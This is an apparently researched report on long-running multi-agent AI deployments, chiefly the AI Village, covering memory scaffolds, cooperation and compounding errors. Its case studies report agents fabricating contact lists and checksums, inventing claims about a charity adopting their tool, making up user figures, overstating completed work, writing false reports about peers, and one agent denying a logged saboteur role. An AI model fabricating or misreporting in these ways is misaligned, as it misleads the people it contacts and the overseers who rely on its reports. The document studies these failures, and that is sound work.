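# What long-running AI agent deployments show about cooperation

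## What is a persistent agent deployment, and why might its length matter?

A persistent agent deployment is a run in which the same AI agents, or the same shared world, continue across many sessions and carry their history forward. Since 2024, several groups have set up such runs to see how language models behave when nobody resets them after each task. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, has kept a growing set of agents working in a shared group chat since April 2025 (AI Village). Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office (Project Vend). The company Emergence AI gave groups of ten agents a simulated town for fifteen days (Emergence World). In the largest of these projects, 35 laboratories let their research agents share a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks (Maier 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*).

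Writers often group *Project Sid* (2024) with these four projects. The company Altera put up to a thousand agents into the game Minecraft and watched them form something like a society. The project was large, but its reported experiments lasted only from 20 minutes to about four hours.

### How an agent carries its past

In this report, an agent is a language model that takes actions through tools in a loop. The model only turns text and images into text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the prompt, carries out the actions, stores notes and controls when the agent runs. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) insist on distinguishing the model from the scaffold in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, because the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

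The AI Village uses a fairly simple version of the loop. According to its FAQ, the server sends the model a prompt with basic instructions, the agent's own notes and the latest events. The model replies with one action, such as a click, a typed command or a message to the group. The server performs the action, takes a screenshot and sends the next prompt. Every round adds text, and a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. So after 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep. The new entry goes at the end of a memory file, and the agent starts a fresh session with that file but without the rest of its recent history. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it.

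Other runs use different stores for the same purpose. The shopkeeping agent in Project Vend had note-taking tools because, as Anthropic explains, the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent an automatic log of events, a diary, and a set of labels recording its relationship with each of the other agents.

A bigger context window does not by itself make an agent persistent. Chen and colleagues point out that a system with a very long window can still start every session blank, while an agent with a small window can keep a long task going through summaries. They also treat task length as separate from persistence. A model that spends nine hours on one programming job and then stops carries nothing over to the next job.

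The usual alternative to a persistent deployment is a short sandbox test, which places agents in a closed setting for minutes, or for a fixed number of turns, and then resets them. Akkil and colleagues liken most agent evaluations to exams, with a discrete task, a clean environment and a quick score. They argue that behavioural drift, group politics and the influence of one company's model on another's take longer to appear. The advantage of short tests is that researchers can run them a hundred times and change one thing at a time, whereas nobody has run the AI Village, a persistent deployment, that many times.

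### Coordination and cooperation

People use "coordination" and "cooperation" loosely, but the difference matters for interpreting the results. Coordination means fitting actions together when the agents want the same outcome. For example, agents who all want to raise money for a charity have to settle who builds the web page and who writes to donors, or two of them may do the same job. Cooperation means working for joint benefit, including when an agent could gain by not doing so. In Emergence World, an agent cooperates when it leaves another's compute credits, the currency of that world, alone even though it could get richer by stealing them.

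Better messages may fix a coordination failure, but they don't address theft, which isn't caused by a lack of information. For most goals in the AI Village, agents either collaborate or work in parallel on their own versions, so a good week there is mainly evidence about coordination.

### Why repeated dealings can make cooperation pay

The standard model of the temptation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R. If both defect, each gets P. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

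Now let the game repeat. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. For a player who values all rounds equally, δ is just the chance that another round will follow. Suppose both players use a permanent-retaliation strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

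A player who defects today gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, steady cooperation and defection are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25.

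This threshold is easy to meet. If δ is the chance of another round, a δ of 0.5 means two rounds on average, and a ten-minute sandbox can run that many. But if the sandbox announces its final round, the agents have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. In this model, then, a persistent deployment matters because the agents expect to meet again, and its length in weeks matters little. The AI Village gives agents good reason to expect this, since they rarely leave and they keep their memory when the goal changes.

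Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection from the start is stable at any δ. The model also assumes that players try to maximize their payoffs and remember who cheated them. But a language model may cooperate in a one-off game simply because its training made it agreeable, and an agent that lost the cheat's name when it last rewrote its memory cannot retaliate.

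### What memory and reputation add

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when there is no temptation to defect. Over a long run, an agent collects notes on what worked, what it promised and whom it can rely on, and other agents collect notes on it. In Project Sid, for example, fifty agents with distinct personalities lived on one map for a little over four hours, and their judgements of how likeable the others were grew more accurate the longer they had dealt with one another. When Altera removed the social-awareness modules to see what they contributed (an ablation), relationships stayed closer to neutral and the gain in accuracy disappeared.

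*OpenLife* (2026) reports a change that developed over weeks among six agents deployed on the chat platform Discord. The researchers measured how well they could tell the agents apart by the text each one wrote unprompted. The agents were almost indistinguishable in early April, most distinct in mid-May, and still much more distinct through June than at the start. In conversation, they sounded alike throughout. A test of a few hours would have missed this change, but the change alone cannot show that accumulated memory caused it, because more agents joined during the deployment and the researchers changed the system after finding that the agents started very little on their own.

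An agent's accumulated history can mislead it. Kozobarich, who followed the AI Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that repeated summaries keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them, so an agent in a later session treats "I checked the document" as settled fact. Chen and colleagues cite a related finding that a scaffold can erase a safety rule set at the start of a run when it compresses the agent's history, because a rule that has not come up for a while looks irrelevant to the task. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording its own misclicks as software errors, and these notes led it to expect that the next misclick would be a software error too. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy of the same model would also have blamed the software.

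A growing archive is also only weak evidence that an agent uses its past. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) documents an agent system that one investigator ran for 306 days. The system had 502 memory files in May and 1,627 in December, but these counts don't show whether the agent read them.

### How errors compound

If a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the failures are independent, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. One memory cycle in the AI Village is 40 actions. An agent that is 99% reliable on each action would complete one cycle without an error 67% of the time, and ten cycles in a row, or 400 actions, about 2% of the time. To complete 400 actions without an error 67% of the time, it would need to be 99.9% reliable on each one.

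The same arithmetic applies to cooperation when partners retaliate permanently, because a single accident can end it. If one round in a hundred contains a misunderstanding that looks like betrayal, two partners who both want to cooperate have a one in three chance of falling out for good within 40 rounds.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They can do better because many mistakes can be repaired. Kozobarich notes that agents in the Village often catch a mismatch within a session by checking their action logs. They can do worse because one error makes the next more likely. In *Project Sid*'s example, a villager is asked what it is eating and answers "a bagel" when it is eating nothing. The answer enters its later prompts, and the agent stops looking for food. In a group, one agent's error can also mislead others. If an agent's speech module promises a neighbour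 a pickaxe while its action module goes exploring, the neighbour may try to mine with a tool that does not exist.

Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is useful only as a null model. Part of their evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a test in which a single agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The formula predicts a smooth decline. Capable models instead made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into what the survey calls a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the context window filled up. A single long run therefore cannot show whether a calm month was typical or lucky.

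### How the group and its surroundings change

The agents and tools in a deployment that lasts for months almost always change, whereas a sandbox usually ends with the ones it began with. AI Digest adds new leading models to the Village as companies release them, and has occasionally retired agents that could not use the tools or kept disrupting the others. For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shopkeeper new tools and new colleagues, including an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Agents in Emergence World can die, vote in new rules and write new tools for everyone, and they read live news and weather. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society open to the public since late August 2025, users create agents and instruct them.

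This turnover tests whether habits and agreements outlast the agents who made them, which a sandbox does not test. It also makes the effect of time harder to isolate. Tekofsky reports that the Village's agents of late 2025 stayed on task and persisted through setbacks far better than those of the spring. But this mostly compares newer models with older ones, so it provides little evidence about whether any particular agent improved with experience.

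### How long the main runs were

A deployment's length can be measured in calendar time, the number of days from start to end, or in running time, the number of hours the agents were active. A run of 30 days at two hours a day has at most 60 running hours, or about 44 if the agents have weekends off. In the table, "at most" marks an upper limit that assumes the agents were active around the clock.

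| Run | Calendar time | Running time | Agents | Independent runs | Goals | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Weekdays since 1 April 2025 | 2 hours a day at first, 8 by 2026 | 4 at first, later 27 | 1 | Mostly shared or parallel, some competitive | Staff set goals, send a few messages a week and approve outreach; viewers could join the chat in the early months |
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month in early 2025 | At most about 720 hours | 1 | 1 | One shop to run at a profit | People restocked the shelves; employees were the customers and haggled |
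| Emergence World | 15 days | At most 360 hours per world | 10 in each of 5 worlds | Several per world, with one of each reported | Separate roles under common rules | Researchers set the roles and rules in advance |
| Research community | 12 weeks | At most 2,016 hours | 936 from 35 laboratories | 1, grown in three stages | Separate topics, shared server and chat | Operators set hardware, budgets and topics |
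| Project Sid | Less than a day per run | Minutes to hours: from 20 minutes to about 4 hours | Mostly 25 to 50; 500 in the largest run analysed | 3 or 4 per condition for roles and taxes; 1 with 500 agents | A shared village goal in the role tests, personal aims elsewhere | Researchers set personalities, rules and a few characters' missions in advance |

The length of Project Vend's first phase comes from the news digest Particle.news (*Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*), and the Village's later size comes from Kozobarich.

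The Village ran for roughly 590 to 660 hours in its first nine months, about a tenth of the hours on the calendar. This estimate is based on the schedule Tekofsky gives, which was two hours each weekday from April to June 2025, three from July to September, and four to five from October to December. A town in Emergence World that lasted its full fifteen days could run for more than half as many hours. Single projects also take much less running time than their calendar length suggests. AI Digest's *Research Robots* describes an experiment on human subjects that the Village ran at AI Digest's request, which took 30 hours spread over two weeks.

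Calendar time still matters for some purposes, because strangers take days to answer an email and a company takes months to release a new model. For studying compounding errors, running time is a better measure, and the number of steps is better still. Running time and step count can differ as widely as calendar time and running time do. Agents in Project Sid's role experiment set themselves a new social goal every five to ten seconds, so each agent set between 120 and 240 goals in a 20-minute run.

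The column of independent runs matters as much as the two columns of time. Tekofsky calls the events of the Village "existence proofs", meaning they show that something can happen, but not how often or why. The same is true of events in the shop and the research community, each of which ran once. Emergence World is a partial exception among the longer runs. Akkil and colleagues repeated each world several times and found the broad outcome consistent, though their detailed published figures come from one run of each. Project Sid's tests of roles and taxes had three or four repeats per condition, but lasted only 20 minutes.

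## What have agents in the AI Village achieved together over months?

The AI Village has run for longer than any of the other deployments, and its agents have raised money for charity, held an event in a park and recruited people for an experiment. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested the format, which was to give 100 agents a computer each, let each pursue its own goal, and stream it all. AI Digest started smaller, with four agents and one shared goal, as Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap*.

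### Setup and growth

Each agent has its own Linux computer with full internet access, a Google Workspace account and access to a shared group chat. It also has an account in a common GitHub organization, where the agents keep their code and publish websites. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each prompt in the action-and-memory loop contains the latest chat messages, so anything one agent posts can affect what the others do next. Binksmith adds that an agent that has forgotten something can ask a question about a range of past dates, which a separate model answers from the full chat transcript.

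To set a goal, staff post a message in the chat and add a reminder to every agent's prompt. In 2025 a goal lasted one to four weeks, or 20 to 80 hours of running time. By mid-2026 the agents usually got a new one each Monday.

The Village grew from four agents to seven by the summer of 2025 and ten by the autumn. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reported 15 agents running four hours a day in June 2026, when the Village cost AI Digest about $10,000 a month. Kozobarich later reported 27 agents running eight hours a day, which amounts to 216 hours of agent work a day, up from eight at the start. Staff usually split the chat into two rooms to keep it manageable, with the most capable model from each leading developer in one and the rest in the other.

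On 6 July 2026, AI Digest stopped setting short shared goals and gave 22 agents a different goal each, to pursue until 6 November. At least ten newer models joined during that period. The Village was therefore at its largest when its agents had no common task, and most of the evidence about agents working together on a shared goal comes from the smaller groups of 2025 and early 2026.

### What the agents produced

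The table lists the main results that depended on people outside the Village. Some details come from AI Digest's logs of each goal. Claude models write these logs, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

| Goal | Dates | Result | Could viewers use the chat? | Other part people played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | April–May 2025 | $1,984 | Yes | Viewers were the main donors |
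| Celebrate a story with 100 people | May–June 2025 | 23 people came | Yes | Attended in person |
| Run competing merchandise stores | June–July 2025 | About $200 in sales | For about half the contest | Viewers were among the customers |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | September 2025 | 39 of 126 participants, no control condition | No | Staff stopped agents from misleading participants |
| Write Substack blogs | Late 2025 | 98 subscribers for the most popular blog | No | Viewers were among the readers |
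| Raise money for charity again | April 2026 | $510 | No | Staff vetted outreach, and one supporter gave detailed feedback |

Two of these are not really joint results. The $200 is the combined sales of stores that competed with each other. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, while Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks misclicking and failing to list a product. The 98 subscribers belonged to a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5.

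The agents worked together on the park event. They wrote an interactive science-fiction story, "Resonance", and spent 33 days looking for a venue and an audience. They wasted more than eight hours of that time on a list of 93 contacts that o3 had invented. The story was performed in Dolores Park in San Francisco for 23 people, or about 25 according to the log. Viewers could advise the agents throughout, and AI Digest reports that free pizzas arrived while the agents were still working out how to order some.

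In September 2025, when viewers could no longer advise them, the agents set out to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. Over two weeks, they designed a study that needed 126 responses and collected 39. Staff stepped in when the agents were about to unintentionally mislead participants about payment and ethics board approval. Several agents worked on the study, but none noticed until after the responses came in that they had never built the different conditions they meant to compare, so the responses could not answer the question. Collecting 39 responses was still an achievement for agents that CAPTCHAs kept blocking.

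The agents have generally found it easier to make things than to get people to use them. In October 2025, they built a web page that checks which benefits a person can claim and emailed more than 50 non-profits about it, but AI Digest found no real-world effect. In November, they sent over 120 emails to promote a daily puzzle game. Many of the emails from these two campaigns contained invented claims about partners or users, and most of the roughly 300 that Claude agents tried to send went to addresses that did not exist. In early 2026, twelve agents built a browser-based role-playing game, a task that did not depend on finding an outside audience.

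### What changed when viewers left the chat

Tekofsky says the chat closed midway through the merchandise contest, which would be early July 2025, while Binksmith says viewers posted until August. Before it closed, viewers both helped and hindered the agents. One told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its thank-you email to a donor would never arrive because Claude had made up the address. Others got the agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos, plan a trip to Warsaw and tutor someone's daughter in mathematics in Spanish. During the merchandise contest, pranksters persuaded some agents that squirrel products were about to boom.

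Binksmith says the early agents needed this help because they were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do. After closing the chat, AI Digest mostly just set goals and stepped in when agents gave up or hit technical problems they could not solve. By mid-2026, staff were sending one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. The agents kept finishing projects, and AI Digest could be more confident that the agents had come up with the strategies themselves.

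It is hard to tell how much difference closing the chat made. The agents lost their helpers and distractions at about the same time as more capable models joined (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 18 August 2025). People also still affected the results. An agent could now write and promote a blog without advice, but many of its readers were already following the Village.

### Two fundraisers a year apart

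In 2025, the four agents had to agree on a charity and raise as much as they could. They chose Helen Keller International, for which they raised $1,481, and later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors, raising another $503. They tried to divide social media by platform. o1 took Reddit and was building up a comment history when the site suspended it as a bot. Its replacement, o3, specialized in making images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the donation page, ran the Twitter account, hosted a question-and-answer session and sent out a press release. It also raised most of the money. Its most popular posts, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, came from a parody in which mosquito executives panic about malaria prevention.

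The other agents had trouble getting their work to Claude and repeatedly failed to share files, until Gemini 2.5 Pro shared a banner image by uploading it to LimeWire, a file-sharing service. Agents also duplicated one another's tracking of donations and wrote so many planning documents that staff had to urge them to do something else.

AI Digest repeated the fundraising exercise in 2026, this time for Doctors Without Borders, with much stronger models and a similar number of hours. According to AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026), only the room with the leading models had this goal. Those models built a 29-page campaign site, a trivia game and a game about medical supply logistics, made two videos, and wrote a poem that would unlock at $500. They raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the earlier total.

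The agents raised less money than the first time mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along, according to Tekofsky (2026) in *More capable AI, less money raised*. Followers had been the main donors the first time. Viewers could no longer chat with the agents, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty now that many people use agents at work. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, having just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents.

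Other choices by the agents probably reduced donations too. Kozobarich reports that they worried people would not trust an AI with donations, so they put more effort into making the campaign verifiable than into reaching potential donors. They also had the wrong target, because for weeks they believed that the 2025 team had raised $232, and at $300 they thought they had beaten it. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, staff corrected them on 14 April. The next day, staff pressed them to do more than post links. The agents then turned more towards human readers and raised another $210 before the campaign closed.

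Some of the difficulty came from the rules. After the email campaigns of 2025, AI Digest had told agents not to send unsolicited messages, and in April 2026 it introduced a tool for requesting exceptions. A bug lost every request on the tool's first day, and approvals were slow after that. The campaign got its best help from a supporter called Minuteandone, who found broken links, suggested making a game and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't.

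Too much changed between the two years to say how much each of these factors mattered. The newer models produced far more, but most of it did not reach people who might donate, so the result is not evidence that they were worse at the work. If a lack of potential donors limits how much the agents raise, a better or larger team will not raise much more unless it finds new ones.

### Did the agents do better together?

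AI Digest gave single agents some of the Village's goals, and Tekofsky reports that they were typically about as effective as the whole group. She mentions only "a few experiments" and gives no scores, so this is more an impression than a measurement. If it is right, the other agents added almost nothing to the outcome, and each member of a ten-agent group achieved about a tenth of what it could have achieved alone.

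One possible reason is that a single strong agent often did most of the useful work. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money in 2025, it might have raised nearly as much without the others. Another is that the agents helped each other but also interfered enough to cancel out the benefit. Every agent lost time to o3's imaginary contacts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software led others to doubt their own computers. Or the result may have depended on something the agents could not change by doing more work, such as the number of people willing to donate. More reliable members might help a group do much better if interference was holding it back, but not if it had run out of donors.

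In the second comparison, talking clearly helped the agents. In August 2025, seven agents competed to finish as many computer games as they could in a week. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it had found.

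A small calculation shows why sharing can help so much. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven agents can finish one game in four and picks a game at random. One agent alone has a 25% chance of picking a game it can finish. The chance that at least one of the seven does so is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87%, and if that agent tells the others, they can all switch to its game. This works even if the agents don't divide up the work or keep promises. But success has to be easy to recognize, and while it usually is with a finished game, it was much harder to tell that o3's contact list was false.

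Telling rivals about an easy game is also a small case of cooperation, since it helped them and put the announcer at a disadvantage. But it is weak evidence of generosity, because agents in the Village post progress updates whatever the goal is, and these agents may not have considered that they were helping their competitors.

The comparisons suggest that working together helped most when the agents did not know which option was best and could easily copy whoever found out. It helped much less, or not at all, on longer projects, where they had to pass files around and rely on one another's reports.

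### Checking one another's work

The agents did another kind of joint work during the four months of separate goals in 2026. Claude Opus 5 began with word puzzles, until a person redirected it to mathematics in late July. By 6 November, according to AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*, it had disproved about 480 conjectures and retracted another 15 claimed disproofs. Many of the conjectures came from computer programs that generate statements about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. To disprove a conjecture that every graph has some property, an agent needs only one graph without it, and other agents can check that graph for themselves.

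Several other agents checked Opus 5's work, although they had goals of their own. At first they mostly reran its checking program to see if they got the same answer. In late October, four agents ran one of these programs and found nothing wrong, while two others read the code and found two defects. Opus 5 then stopped describing reruns as independent verification. On the final day, GPT-6.1 Terra noticed that a script never checked whether the program generating the graphs had finished properly. Opus 5 fixed the script in under three minutes, and about an hour later Terra's full rerun found no problems.

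Agents also caught errors outside mathematics. GPT-6.1 Terra reread a scanned archive document and found that a $90 discrepancy reported by GPT-6 Sol came from two misread digits. Claude Opus 4.8 found that seven comments DeepSeek-V3.2 had reported posting did not exist.

This is better evidence for the value of a group than the fundraisers are, because the reviewers found mistakes that the agent doing the work had missed. But adding reviewers doesn't always help. In early 2026, a section of the Village's operations handbook failed to upload, and AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* describes five agents separately confirming the problem in the last nine minutes of the day, when one would have been enough. In the mathematics work, two agents reading the code were more useful than four repeating the same run.

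The longest partnership of the period was between Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote serial fiction and poetry, and Claude Opus 4.8, which published it. It lasted from July to November and produced thousands of chapters and more than 4,600 poems. This is a clear example of two agents keeping to different roles for months, but the arrangement had practical reasons. Staff had given Opus 4.8 the goal of helping every other agent succeed, and Gemini needed someone to publish for it because its email and command-line tools kept failing. On the last day, Opus 4.8 was still asking which of several duplicate poems was the right version.

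### How the model families differed

Claude models led on nearly every goal in 2025. Tekofsky names only two clear exceptions: o3 won the debate contest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won at chess by using Stockfish, a chess program. The gap between Claude versions was also large. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight matches and made eight exhibits. But Claude agents tended to exaggerate. Opus 4 reported completing more than 50 tests of a benchmark the agents had designed, when it had done only a fraction of them.

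OpenAI's models more often drifted away from the shared goal. GPT-4o kept pausing itself. Its successor, GPT-4.1, wrote false reports about what others were doing, and staff eventually asked it to pause. o3 and GPT-5 worked on spreadsheets instead of their assignments, sometimes for weeks. GPT-5.2 had not done this by the end of 2025, but during the 2026 fundraiser GPT-5.4 kept busy by searching the Village's history over and over.

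Gemini models were the most likely to misread their situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, but it was actually misclicking. Gemini 3 Pro coped with setbacks much better, but once emptied an inbox by archiving every message. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a sensible note to avoid some repetitive discussion threads. While condensing its memory, it then rewrote the note as a warning that the threads threatened its sanity.

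DeepSeek-V3.2 could not process images, so it worked through typed commands and sometimes asked other agents to do tasks that required seeing a screen. This is one of the few cases in the Village where agents had a strong practical reason to divide work. Shaastra reports that while the group was testing its role-playing game, DeepSeek-V3.2 also appointed itself taskmaster and demanded progress updates from a struggling GPT agent every 30 seconds.

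Some of these tendencies persisted across versions, which suggests that they come partly from how each company trains its models. But the Village normally has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so a habit could also come from that copy's history. AI Digest has a partial check on this, because it also ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 in different software, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months, Binksmith and colleagues noticed no major difference in competence between the two. For that model at least, neither the Village's software nor one copy's memories seems to have affected competence much.

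## How does joint work break down in a group that keeps running?

An agent's own habits explain only part of what went wrong in the AI Village. When o3 invented a list of contacts in June 2025, the mistake became a serious problem because three other agents believed it. AI Digest publishes the agents' chat, reasoning and memory files, so readers can often trace an error like this from one agent to the next.

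### A contact list that never existed

While the agents were looking for people to invite to their event in the park, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Claude took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that o3 gave checksums, which are codes computed from a file's contents, for files that did not exist. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search.

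Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. The belief then lasted because the agents wrote the list into their memory files, so they had several records of it that all came from one message by o3.

The agents should have stopped looking for the list sooner, because each failed search was evidence that it did not exist. Suppose an agent starts out 95% sure that the list exists, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that a search would miss a real file half the time. Each failed search halves the odds, so after five of them the agent should think the list probably does not exist. But if its memory file mentions the list and not the failed searches, the agent starts the next session back at 19 to 1.

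People had been signing up for the event, but the agents thought nobody was coming until two days beforehand, when Claude Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight responses.

Not everything an agent shares catches on like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the others an illustration for their story, and they ignored it. AI Digest does not know why o3's claim caught on and the illustration didn't. It may have helped that the claim gave the other agents something to do.

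### A confession the group talked itself out of

In March 2026, AI Digest asked twelve agents to build a browser game together while some of them sabotaged it. Each morning, every agent rolled a die in private. Any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and tried to slip references to eggs into the code. The agents could hold up to four five-minute meetings a day to vote someone out until the next morning (AI Digest, *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!*, 2026). Twelve dice produce two saboteurs a day on average, and none on only about one day in nine, so the agents had good reason to be suspicious.

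In Kozobarich's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied it. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologized for spreading unverified information. As with the contact list, one confident agent misled the group, this time into doubting something true.

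The agents also wrongly convicted GPT-5. Technical problems had kept it quiet on the first day, which made the others wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden message. It turned the spacing into a string of 14 letters, each an E or a G, and found the word "EGG", but a random string of that kind contains "EGG" about 90% of the time. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that the vote against GPT-5 was unanimous and that GPT-5 apologized.

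Another unanimous vote in the same game was correct. Opus 4.5 had tried to add an omelette, an automatic scan for banned words flagged it, and the others voted it out within minutes. The two votes looked equally convincing, but only this one followed a check that could have had a different result. The finished game contained only two egg references, a phoenix and an egg shape that Opus 4.6 drew with styling code, which a word scan could not catch.

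### An experiment on shared false memories

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a group can talk an agent out of something it knows, using 4,838 multiple-choice questions and 13 models. Each model first answered alone. It then saw other agents argue for a particular wrong answer and answered again, either immediately or later. In the later condition, the researchers reduced the discussion to a short summary of its conclusions and gave the model only that summary in a new conversation. This is similar to an agent in the Village starting a new session from its memory file.

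The main measure is the share of questions that the model got right alone but wrong after the discussion:

shift rate = (right alone and wrong afterwards) / (right alone).

The table gives some of the results for groups whose members had no special roles.

| Model | Shift rate, answering immediately | Shift rate, answering from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
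| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

In other groups, the agents had scripted roles: one introduced the error, one invented supporting details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubt before agreeing. These groups were usually more persuasive, and raised Claude 4 Sonnet's immediate shift rate from 15% to 35%. Xu and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5's shift rate in these groups fell from 31% to 1.67% when it answered from a summary, but the 1.67% figure doesn't fit their other results. GPT-5 got about 18% of questions wrong alone, so with so few shifts it could have got at most 19% wrong, but they report 39%. The numbers in the table don't have this inconsistency.

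Summarizing weakened the false belief in 12 of the 13 models in the experiment, but in the Village it seems to have helped false beliefs survive. One likely reason is that the experiment counted only facts the models had already learned in training, so a model could use that knowledge once the group was gone. Training includes no information about whether a teammate has a contact list. The experiment also used only one summary, after which the model had no more contact with the group, while agents in the Village kept mentioning the list to one another.

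Making agents more stubborn solves only part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues trained the Llama model only to resist false stories, its shift rate in the scripted groups fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But it gave up 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents were right, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever they said. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training cut that figure to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false stories.

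### What summaries lose

Gemini 3.1 Pro's note about discussion threads is the clearest example of a summary changing a belief, because AI Digest had the memory file from before and after the rewrite. The note originally listed threads to avoid in order to save time. Tekofsky found that the rewritten note kept the list but gave the reason as preventing "context collapse within the simulation". The instruction was still harmless, but the original reason would have been unavailable to a later session.

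o3 had a related habit. When it could not find the data it needed, it made up plausible placeholders, and later forgot that they were placeholders. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, compared it with the other agents and found that none of them did this regularly. Asked to create a personal website with an empty memory, for instance, o3 invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it.

The claims about the charity Heifer International are harder to explain. In October 2025, the agents were emailing non-profits about their benefits checker, and only Heifer replied. Two of its representatives declined, one writing to Claude Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" their work, and that this was "social proof". In later emails, Claude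 Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. By the end, according to Kozobarich, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Trying to persuade strangers probably did more damage than losing context in the memory summaries, although Kozobarich treats the memory entries as part of the cause. Opus 4.1's memory file still contained the rejection, right beside the claim of social proof, and both were in its prompt when it wrote the false emails. The Claude agents also exaggerated when they promoted their puzzle game, without a misleading claim from Sonnet 4.5 to prompt them. Most were accurate at first and started inventing things after five to ten emails. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers, the only justification in its reasoning was that such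 numbers would "demonstrate relevance".

Deliberate deception seems to have been rare. AI Digest later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. Tekofsky found no such statement behind the Heifer emails.

### When preparation replaces the task

Agents can also fail to make progress even when everything they agree on is true. Staff once gave the Village's agents a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world and encouraged them to think of uses for it. Claude Opus 4 suggested an artwork large enough to see from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents praised each idea and added to it. Within five minutes, the plan had become the Global Data Mosaic, with buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure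 and activities across 24 time zones. o3 started on a flowchart that included an analytics dashboard and a backup system for email. Kozobarich points out that each addition made sense given the one before. For example, if people are going to submit material, the organizers need somewhere to put it.

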